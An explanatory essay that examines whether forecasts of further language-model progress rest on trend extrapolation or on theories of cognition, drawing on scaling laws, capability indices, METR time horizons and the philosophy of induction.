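# Does the expectation of further progress in language models rest on a theory of cognition or on extrapolation?

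## How language models improve, and two kinds of reason to expect more

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2019 each generation has been able to do more than the one before, and many of the people who build, fund and regulate these systems expect that to continue, for two kinds of reason. One is that measured performance has improved for years, so it will probably keep improving. The other is a claim about thinking, for example that predicting text really well requires understanding what the text describes, so a better predictor is also a better thinker. People often give both kinds of reason together, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

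### Training and measurement

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often whole words, or parts of words when the word is rare. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over a very large body of text and code. Nobody has to label the text by hand because, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the earlier words in a sequence narrow down the next one, and the next one is there to check against. Developers then test the model on text they kept out of training, so that it cannot score well by memorising.

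The score on that test is the loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three penalties are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. That loss corresponds to a probability of 36%, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. It is below their ordinary mean of 50% because the logarithm heavily penalizes the one bad miss.

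Companies usually keep the real figures private. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99. It puts a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%. The difference compounds with each token, so over a passage of a hundred tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the true text roughly ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

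OpenAI measured these numbers on its own code, so they aren't comparable with a loss measured on novels or news. Comparing the two models also assumes that both split text into the same tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

Pretraining by itself produces a model that continues text. Getting one that answers questions, works through a proof or finishes a job takes further training. Much of that is now reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes such as a correct answer or code that runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss measures only the raw pretrained model, not the effect of this later training. A Chinese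 news report on Kaplan's figures, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists three OpenAI models with nearly identical losses: GPT-4o and o1 at about 0.904, and o3 at 0.902. On an index that merges many tests of ability, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower, and so better, loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. thezvi concludes from OpenAI's published curve that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. So a person who expects "more progress" could mean lower loss or better use of a model whose loss has barely moved, and the two need separate forecasts.

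Developers measure finished models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking. One of these, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Random guessing gets 25%, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the test. Scores levelled off because they were close to this limit, and anyone who treated MMLU as a measure of intelligence would have wrongly concluded that models had stopped improving. Researchers have tried to get round this by merging many benchmarks into one index, or by measuring how long a task a model can complete, but the problem remains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving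 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Language models are strong systems at the end of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system that boots on a laptop. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judges that the model "almost" matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and describes its gaps as uneven and no longer a matter of simple errors.

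### Two tide tables

A clerk and an astronomer could each make a tide table for the same harbour. The clerk would extend the pattern in the harbour's records, where high water has come about fifty minutes later each day and the biggest tides shortly after new and full moon. The astronomer would calculate the tides from the law of gravitation, the motions of the Moon and the Sun, and the shape of the coast. The two tables may agree to the minute. If they do, a sailor planning a departure can use either, and even a year of correct predictions would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

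If the town builds a breakwater, the clerk's table will be wrong, and the clerk couldn't have predicted this from the ledger because every entry was made before the breakwater existed. The astronomer can add it to the calculation and make a new table before the tides change. The astronomer can also make a table for a bay where nobody has kept records, which the clerk cannot do.

The calculation can fail in a different way. If the astronomer is wrong about the Moon's pull, the table will be wrong from the first day and in every harbour. The clerk's table would be just as good even if the clerk were wrong about why the sea rises.

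Forecasts about language models can rest on past scores or on a theory of thinking. Those based on past scores are reliable only if future conditions resemble past ones, including the supply of text, the training method, and the range of tasks. A forecast based on a theory of thinking can reach further, but it depends on the theory being right. This difference matters most for the most disputed forecasts, which concern systems that outdo every human expert at everything, because there are no past scores for such systems.

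Real tide tables combine astronomy, which gives the timing of the tide's cycles, with local measurement, which gives the size of each cycle. Forecasts about AI usually combine theory with measurement too. But astronomers are confident in their theory because gravitation has successfully explained so much else, and no theory of thinking has a comparable record.

### Three grounds for a forecast

The simplest reason to expect further progress is the past trend. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index of model capability, calls the result of projecting the overall trend forward a "naive forecast". Such a forecast requires only a measure of performance and a record of past results. The weak scaling hypothesis, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's name for the claim that loss falls as a power law of training computation, is the same kind of reason. Someone can accept it without an opinion about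 why it holds or what a model with lower loss will be able to do.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated this progress. The acceleration does not refute the weak scaling hypothesis, which relates loss to computation rather than time. The trend over time also depends on how fast companies add computation and how well they use it.

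Another ground for expecting progress is a causal account of what drives the curve: money, chips, data and research effort. Epoch AI gives this kind of account when it estimates how much of the progress came from more training computation and how much from better software. OpenAI attributes its own acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only in smaller part to AI doing some of the work. The company is in the best position to know, but its essay gives no breakdown. Sometimes the evidence is only that dates coincide, which fits a causal explanation but doesn't establish it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a 90% acceleration in the best index scores in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement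 learning.

A forecaster with a causal account predicts progress from its inputs, such as funding and chips. If funding dries up or the chip supply stalls, this forecaster expects a slowdown before any test score shows it. But the account covers only those inputs. A forecaster can use it to estimate how many chips a company will have in 2028, but it doesn't include a reason why more chips should make models more capable. Forecasters take the relationship between chips and ability from the past record, so most causal forecasts contain some plain extrapolation, which is easy to overlook because the rest looks so concrete.

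A theory of what thinking is would explain how lower loss or more training turns into ability. Two such theories are the most influential among people who expect more progress. The prediction thesis holds that a system which predicts text well enough must model, and so understand, whatever produced the text. The general learner thesis holds that a simple learning method is enough for general intelligence, given enough computation, varied data and a suitable objective. If either is right, there is a reason to expect lower loss or more training to keep producing ability, and the past record is an example of a more general principle.

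Sceptics of scaling also rely on theories of thinking. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Transformer's 2026 survey of dissenting researchers, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It reports that the sceptics share a conviction that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient of intelligence that training on text cannot recreate. The best known of them, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants systems that predict compressed, abstract states of the world instead of words or pixels, and that learn by acting in it.

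Sceptics can point out that current AI systems need far more experience than people do to learn. Transformer compares a Florida teenager, who can pass a driving test after about fifty supervised hours, with Waymo's driving software, which has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. That software is not a language model, but language models also need vastly more text than any child hears. Nobody disputes this difference, but it doesn't by itself show that there is a ceiling on what these systems can learn. A slow learner with an enormous supply of experience may still reach the same level of skill, and claiming that it can't requires a theory about what is missing. In this dispute, then, the trend of past improvement mostly supports the optimists, while much of the sceptics' case rests on a view of the mind.

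### Amodei's answer in 2023

One person may hold all three grounds at once, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Patel first asked why large amounts of computation, applied to broad enough data, produce intelligence. Amodei replied that "we still don't know", and that it is "almost entirely an empirical fact". He guessed that larger models pick up ever subtler patterns in language, one layer after another, but said he was hand-waving. He was most puzzled by how smooth the improvement is.

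Amodei, who said this, had staked his career on scaling, and in the same conversation he gave both kinds of reason for expecting it to keep working. Between 2014 and 2017 he had watched larger models and more data bring steady gains in speech recognition, then in the video game Dota, then in robotics, and he extrapolated from that curve to conclude that the pattern was general. Asked what might stop it, he named shortages of two causal inputs, data and computation, and said he would not bet on either.

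But Amodei also had a theory. Text is full of stories in which, say, Mary puts something in a room and Chuck takes it away while she isn't looking. To predict the words that describe what Mary believes, a model has to work out what she does and doesn't know, which psychologists also test in children. To predict what follows "two plus two equals", it needs the answer. Amodei said he had reasoned from this that there was "kind of no limit" to what next-word prediction could teach.

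Amodei separated the three grounds when Patel asked how he would explain a plateau. Leaving aside shortages and a poor choice of network design, he said he would blame the training objective. The tokens that matter most in expert programming, for instance, may be so rare that the common ones outweigh them. In that case he would turn to some form of reinforcement learning. So if the curve had failed, he would have given up the prediction thesis, or at least stopped relying on it, but kept the broader expectation that some objective would work at scale.

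In 2020 he thought that GPT-3 had already learned much of the essence of language, and he wondered whether reinforcement learning would be a more efficient path than further scaling. Scaling then improved the models more than he had expected. He said he had been wrong about most things when he relied on theoretical pictures of this kind, and gave this as a reason for being an empiricist. It is a fair reason, though the idea about reinforcement learning, which he doubted in 2023, looks better now, given how much of the progress up to late 2025 came from training after pretraining.

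Amodei also distinguished the loss, which researchers could sometimes predict to several significant figures, from particular abilities such as arithmetic or coding, which could arrive abruptly. He compared this to being able to predict the average weather but not the weather on a given day. Three years later, developers have a longer loss curve and much stronger models, but they still can't predict particular abilities the way they predict the loss. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI nevertheless expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki does not know what they will be. At that level, a model would typically give the right token a probability of about one half.

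## What is extrapolated: prediction error, capability scores and task length

Pachocki's forecast of new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.7 extends a curve of prediction error. Epoch AI's naive forecast extends a curve of test scores, and METR's best-known chart tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish. People call each of these "the trend". Researchers usually plot prediction error against the computation used in training, but they plot test scores and task length against time, and these two kinds of plot support different conclusions.

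### Loss against computation

The formula that made the loss curve famous comes from the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues. They trained models of several sizes and recorded how the loss fell during training. The lowest loss that any of the models reached with a given amount of computation lay close to a power law:

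L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss per token in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, so the formula gives GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18% for the right token. A thousand times more computation multiplies the loss by 0.718, which lowers it to about 1.24 and raises the typical probability to 29%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.048), or about 1.9 million, times the computation.

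The essayist Gwern Branwen used this formula in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) to ask what another thousandfold increase would bring. Branwen put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and inferred that the loss had roughly halved. The two figures appear to be in different units, bits for GPT-2 and nats for GPT-3. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, which gives a loss of 3.3 in bits (the base-2 logarithm) but 2.30 in nats (the natural logarithm). The loss therefore fell by about a quarter, and even that is rough because OpenAI tested the two models on different text. The correction helps Branwen's argument, because the further 28% fall that the formula gives for a thousandfold increase is then at least as big a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whereas Branwen had taken it to be smaller.

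The formula can't hold for ever. It has the loss heading towards zero, which would mean predicting every token with certainty, and no amount of training can reveal which of several equally good words a writer happened to pick. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D the number of tokens in its training. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion of the former and 1.4 trillion of the latter, which gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. An infinitely large model with infinite text would still have a loss of 1.69. On this formula, then, no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's loss. (The 1.24 above doesn't contradict the floor, because the two teams used different text and split it differently.)

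The floor is estimated from the fitted curve rather than observed, and the estimate depends on the fitting method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted data reconstructed from DeepMind's charts and got a floor of 1.82. On that estimate, a bigger model and more text could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most about 0.16, compared with 0.25 on the original fit.

Each formula describes how loss falls for one network design and one source of text. The researchers kept these nearly constant while varying the size of the model and the amount of training, so they could attribute the improvement to scale. There are several competing explanations for why the relationship is a power law.

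### A capability index against the calendar

To follow progress for longer than a single benchmark allows, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, turned to item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, and predicts the score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

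With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% when its capability is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. With a steeper slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores, which in the 2025 paper came from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models' scores link those benchmarks. The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The resulting score is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

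Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 at the start of that period, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Extending the non-reasoning trend to June 2026 would have given a score of about 144.

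Epoch AI also extended the newer line beyond its data, forecasting a score of about 168 for the second week of November 2026, with a 90% band from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that week and scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. That is at the very top of the band, so it is only just consistent with the straight line. A single score like this could be scatter or the start of a steeper slope.

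Small differences on the index mean little. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by about two points, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the September 2026 edition.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves for AI progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fits each curve to the earlier models, measures its error on models released over the following six months, then moves the cut-off forward by one model and repeats. On the ECI, on a combined mathematics score and on the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for their predecessors. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

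But several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. The curves' forecasts are similar for the next six months but very different for the next ten years. The best-fitting pair of lines also includes the 2024 break, so a forecaster can use it to estimate the current slope but not when that slope will change.

Progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, didn't accelerate. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers can train on most easily because a computer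 can check the answers.

### Task length against the calendar

METR proposed a more tangible measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.

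Suppose a model completes half of the four-hour tasks and 73% of the one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so the model's predicted success rate on sixteen-hour tasks is 27%. Its 80% horizon is only about 35 minutes, so "can do four-hour tasks" is a poor summary of what an employer could hand over.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in the original set. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were research problems that take at least eight hours. Around 34% of the collection from which METR drew the 97 had public solutions, so models may have seen some answers in training. That could inflate any model's time horizon. It would change the trend only if newer models had memorised more than older ones, which is possible, but the 34%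 figure doesn't show it.

On this measure, the frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In those six months, the horizon doubled less than once if the true figure is 5 hours, which is about the old pace, and more than four times if it is 66 hours.

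The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and locating the point where a model starts failing requires tasks that it fails. METR had enlarged the set only a month before, which cut the upper bound for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But METR had timed people on only 5 of the new set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. It also found that the trend shifts somewhat with the mix of tasks.

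The kind of work affects the horizon more than any of this. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every seven months, that gap equals three to four years of progress. Later in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* described the 50% measure as mostly saturated, so the most quoted curve in the field is now least informative about the newest models.

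### What the calendar curves mix together

A trend in model performance over time combines the effects of everything companies change between releases, including larger training runs, better text, new network designs, reinforcement learning, and more computation spent while the model answers. Several of these changes arrived together in 2024, and test scores alone can't separate their effects. So neither the ECI trend nor the time-horizon trend is a scaling law, even if it follows a straight line.

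Ho and colleagues tried to separate two sources of progress, more computation and better methods. They combined capability scores with estimates of training computation and found that developers need about one-sixth as much computation each year to reach the same capability. If a company triples its training computation in a year while its methods become six times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 18 times the computation. On a logarithmic scale, the factor of 6 makes up 62% of the factor of 18, so better methods account for 62% of the gain. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of overall progress.

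Such shares assume that the two factors are independent. If a new method helps a large model more than a small one, part of the gain comes from the method and the model's size together, and there is no single correct way to divide that part. Discovering methods also takes computation, because researchers find them by running experiments.

Kaplan, of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These models used less than a third of the computation that Branwen asked about in 2020, which was a thousand times GPT-3's, or about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' computation have typically been too high. If outside researchers overestimated how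 fast computation was growing, they will have credited computation with gains that came from better methods, and the sixfold figure may be too low. Kaplan still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

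METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this share very uncertain. The estimate concerns only the change of pace, so computation may well have kept contributing at its usual rate. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

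Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's public releases alone can be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the chart includes unreleased models.

Forecasters who extend a loss formula assume that the training recipe will behave at larger scales as it did at smaller ones. To extend the ECI or the time horizon, they have to assume that companies will keep finding better recipes at the present rate, and no formula connects money or chips to that rate.

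### Whether there is a quantity to extend

We can say that progress has doubled in speed only if a rise from 150 to 160 on the index is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so we can use these measures to rank models but not to determine how much better one is than another.

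The ECI's S-shaped (logistic) equation determines the spacing between its scores. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. That ratio follows from the choice of curve and is not an empirical finding. A curve made of straight segments fits the same scores about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the data give little reason to prefer either spacing. Lewis grants that the choice barely changes the broad picture.

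Time horizons have a fixed unit, but treating that unit as a measure of capability gives strange results. METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have added more capability than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis also finds that the horizon doubles with about every six-percentage-point increase in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. The same test results therefore form a nearly straight line when plotted as percentages and an explosive curve when plotted in minutes.

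Lewis suggests that task length may grow exponentially because of how human working time increases with difficulty. A problem slightly beyond someone's ability can take many times longer than one slightly within it, so steady gains in the difficulty of tasks that models can complete appear as exponential gains in human time. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks taken from METR's code, its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to be timed.

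The gaps between four models on the index only loosely match the gaps between their time horizons. The index scores are Epoch AI's from September 2026, and the horizons are those Lee lists.

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon | ECI points per doubling of the horizon since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes | 5.0 |
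| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours | 2.5 |

Both columns put the models in the same order, but a doubling of the horizon corresponded to five index points at the start and half that at the end. Noise could account for some of this change, given the interval on the last horizon. Even so, extrapolating the index and extrapolating the horizon produce forecasts that differ in more than their units.

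Lewis also suspects that a change in benchmarks may have produced the apparent acceleration in 2024. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. METR's set changes in a similar way where single-step tasks give way to longer ones. Steady progress could look faster as models reached the tests that separate them more sharply, and the ECI and the time horizon would then share a distortion instead of confirming each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't separate models very sharply, showed no acceleration, as expected if this explanation is right. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers hadn't trained for WeirdML, fits that result equally well. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the statistical model may have corrected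 properly for the sharper tests.

An older dispute in psychology underlies these questions. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), Joel Michell argued that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question. Lengths, for example, are additive, since two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. Michell complained that psychologists assign numbers to mental attributes without first testing whether the attributes have this kind of structure.

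Some tests of whether ability and difficulty are each a single quantity don't require adding anything. If they are, a model that beats another on easy tasks should also beat it on hard tasks of the same kind. METR's method fits a curve of success rate against task length for each model, and lets some curves be steeper than others. Two curves with different slopes cross, so one model can have the longer 50% horizon while the other has the longer 80% horizon. The slopes are similar enough that this is a minor problem within METR's tasks, but it is a much larger problem between kinds of task, such as coding and vision.

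Michell also found a paradox in the kind of statistics that the ECI uses. If every model above a certain level passed a test and every model below it failed, a set of such tests would put the models in exact order but provide no information about the distances between them. The statistics estimate those distances entirely from inconsistencies in the models' results, so eliminating the inconsistencies would make the tests better but the distances impossible to estimate.

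A forecaster can reasonably answer Michell and Lewis that predicting next year's score only takes a scale on which past scores extrapolated well, whether or not it measures a real quantity. Epoch AI's trials on later models are a way of finding such a scale. The same answer applies to predicting events that anyone can check, such as a model finishing a given kind of job. But claims that AI is "twice as capable", or a fixed distance from human intelligence, do require a scale that measures a real quantity.

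General intelligence is the usual candidate for what a capability index measures. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a common factor, g, to explain this. AI benchmark scores are correlated in the same way, which is why one number can summarise them. On Spearman's view, something real inside the person causes the correlations, and an index that captures them measures it, however imperfectly.

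Correlations don't require a common cause, however. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow: a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn history, and reading history enlarges the vocabulary. Take two abilities, x and y, whose natural limits K₁ and K₂ are unrelated across people, and let each add a fraction m of itself to the other. They settle at

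x = K₁ + m·y and y = K₂ + m·x

If the limits vary equally, the correlation between x and y is 2m / (1 + m²), which is 0.55 when m is 0.3. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a sizeable general factor, though the model doesn't include one.

Correlations between scores don't distinguish Spearman's explanation from mutualism. In language models, the common factor could also largely reflect how recent and expensive a model is, because a company with more chips, better text and more researchers tends to improve its models at everything at once. Extrapolating the index doesn't require choosing among these explanations as long as the correlations last. If developers put most of their effort into coding and mathematics, the component scores may become less correlated, and the index would then depend heavily on which benchmarks it includes.

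The measurement of temperature had a similar history. Mercury and alcohol thermometers space degrees slightly differently, and physicists had no scale independent of the liquid until they could define temperature using thermodynamics. Lewis raises the possibility that a theory of intelligence could likewise supply a unit of measurement for AI.

One formal definition has existed since 2007, when Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence*. They defined an agent's intelligence as its average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

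Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. The definition doesn't depend on people or exams, and it puts every possible agent on one scale. No computer can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

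A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating it into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians usually ignore because it makes no difference to very long programs. In this formula, however, program length is in an exponent, so an extra 100 bits divides an environment's weight by 2^100. The sum also depends mostly on short programs, for which 100 bits is a large addition.

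*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that any agent a computer can run, however unintelligent, gets a score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. Other choices give AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be optimal, a score close to the minimum. Changing the reference machine can thus reverse the order of agents, whereas changing the equation behind the ECI changes the distances between models but largely preserves their order.

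## Whether a trend alone can justify a forecast

A forecaster who has settled on a scale still needs a reason to treat past scores as evidence about future ones. David Hume argued in 1739 that logic can't supply one, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change tomorrow. Experience can't supply one either, since past patterns are evidence about the future only if we already assume that patterns last. Someone who expects scaling to keep working because it always has is reasoning in this circle, and so is someone who calculates next year's tides by assuming that gravitation will still hold, so Hume's problem gives no reason to prefer a theory to a trend.

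Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle is more awkward for people who extend curves. Call an object "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From the same evidence, the first description leads us to expect that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

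Capability curves have the same problem. METR's time horizon might double every seven months indefinitely, or it might do so until the end of 2026 and then stay level. Past models fit both rules equally well. The second rule looks contrived because it mentions a date, but how simple a curve looks depends on the axes, as Lewis's replotting of METR's results showed. Assuming the simplest curve therefore gives different forecasts on different scales. Goodman advised preferring the descriptions that people have projected successfully before, which makes the record of past forecasts important.

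John Norton, a philosopher of science, proposed in 2003 that there is no general rule of induction, and that facts about each subject justify the inductive inferences people make in it. A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element nearly always share a melting point. The same inference fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

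The loss formulas are closer to Norton's example of bismuth, since researchers held the network design and the text nearly constant. The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to his example of wax, because it reflects the mix of chips, text and training methods that companies happened to use. To extend it, a forecaster needs facts about the companies, such as whether they will keep spending and finding better methods. On Norton's account, then, the forecast requires background knowledge, but that knowledge could concern inputs and needn't include a theory of thinking.

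### Lindy's law

A common objection to extrapolating a rising curve is that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shape. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts this but points out that it doesn't help us predict when the curve will flatten. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off in countries where they kept falling, and energy forecasters made the same kind of mistake about the growth of solar power.

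Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate when an epidemic will slow. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, which predicts that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The formula follows from one assumption. Suppose that a trend will last L years in all, has lasted T years so far, and that we come across it at a random moment in its life. The fraction already past, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within a further t years if L is less than T + t, which means that the fraction is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of that is

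P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T)

Alexander dates the current run of progress from 2019, which makes T seven years. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%, and there is an even chance that it lasts at least another seven. (Alexander also calls seven years the average, but it is only the median. The formula gives so much probability to very long durations that the average is infinite.)

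Other start dates are just as defensible. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off around 2012, and the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The table gives the time from each date to May 2026, when Alexander was writing.

| Start of the trend | Time elapsed | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 42% |
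| Language-model scaling, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% | 86% |

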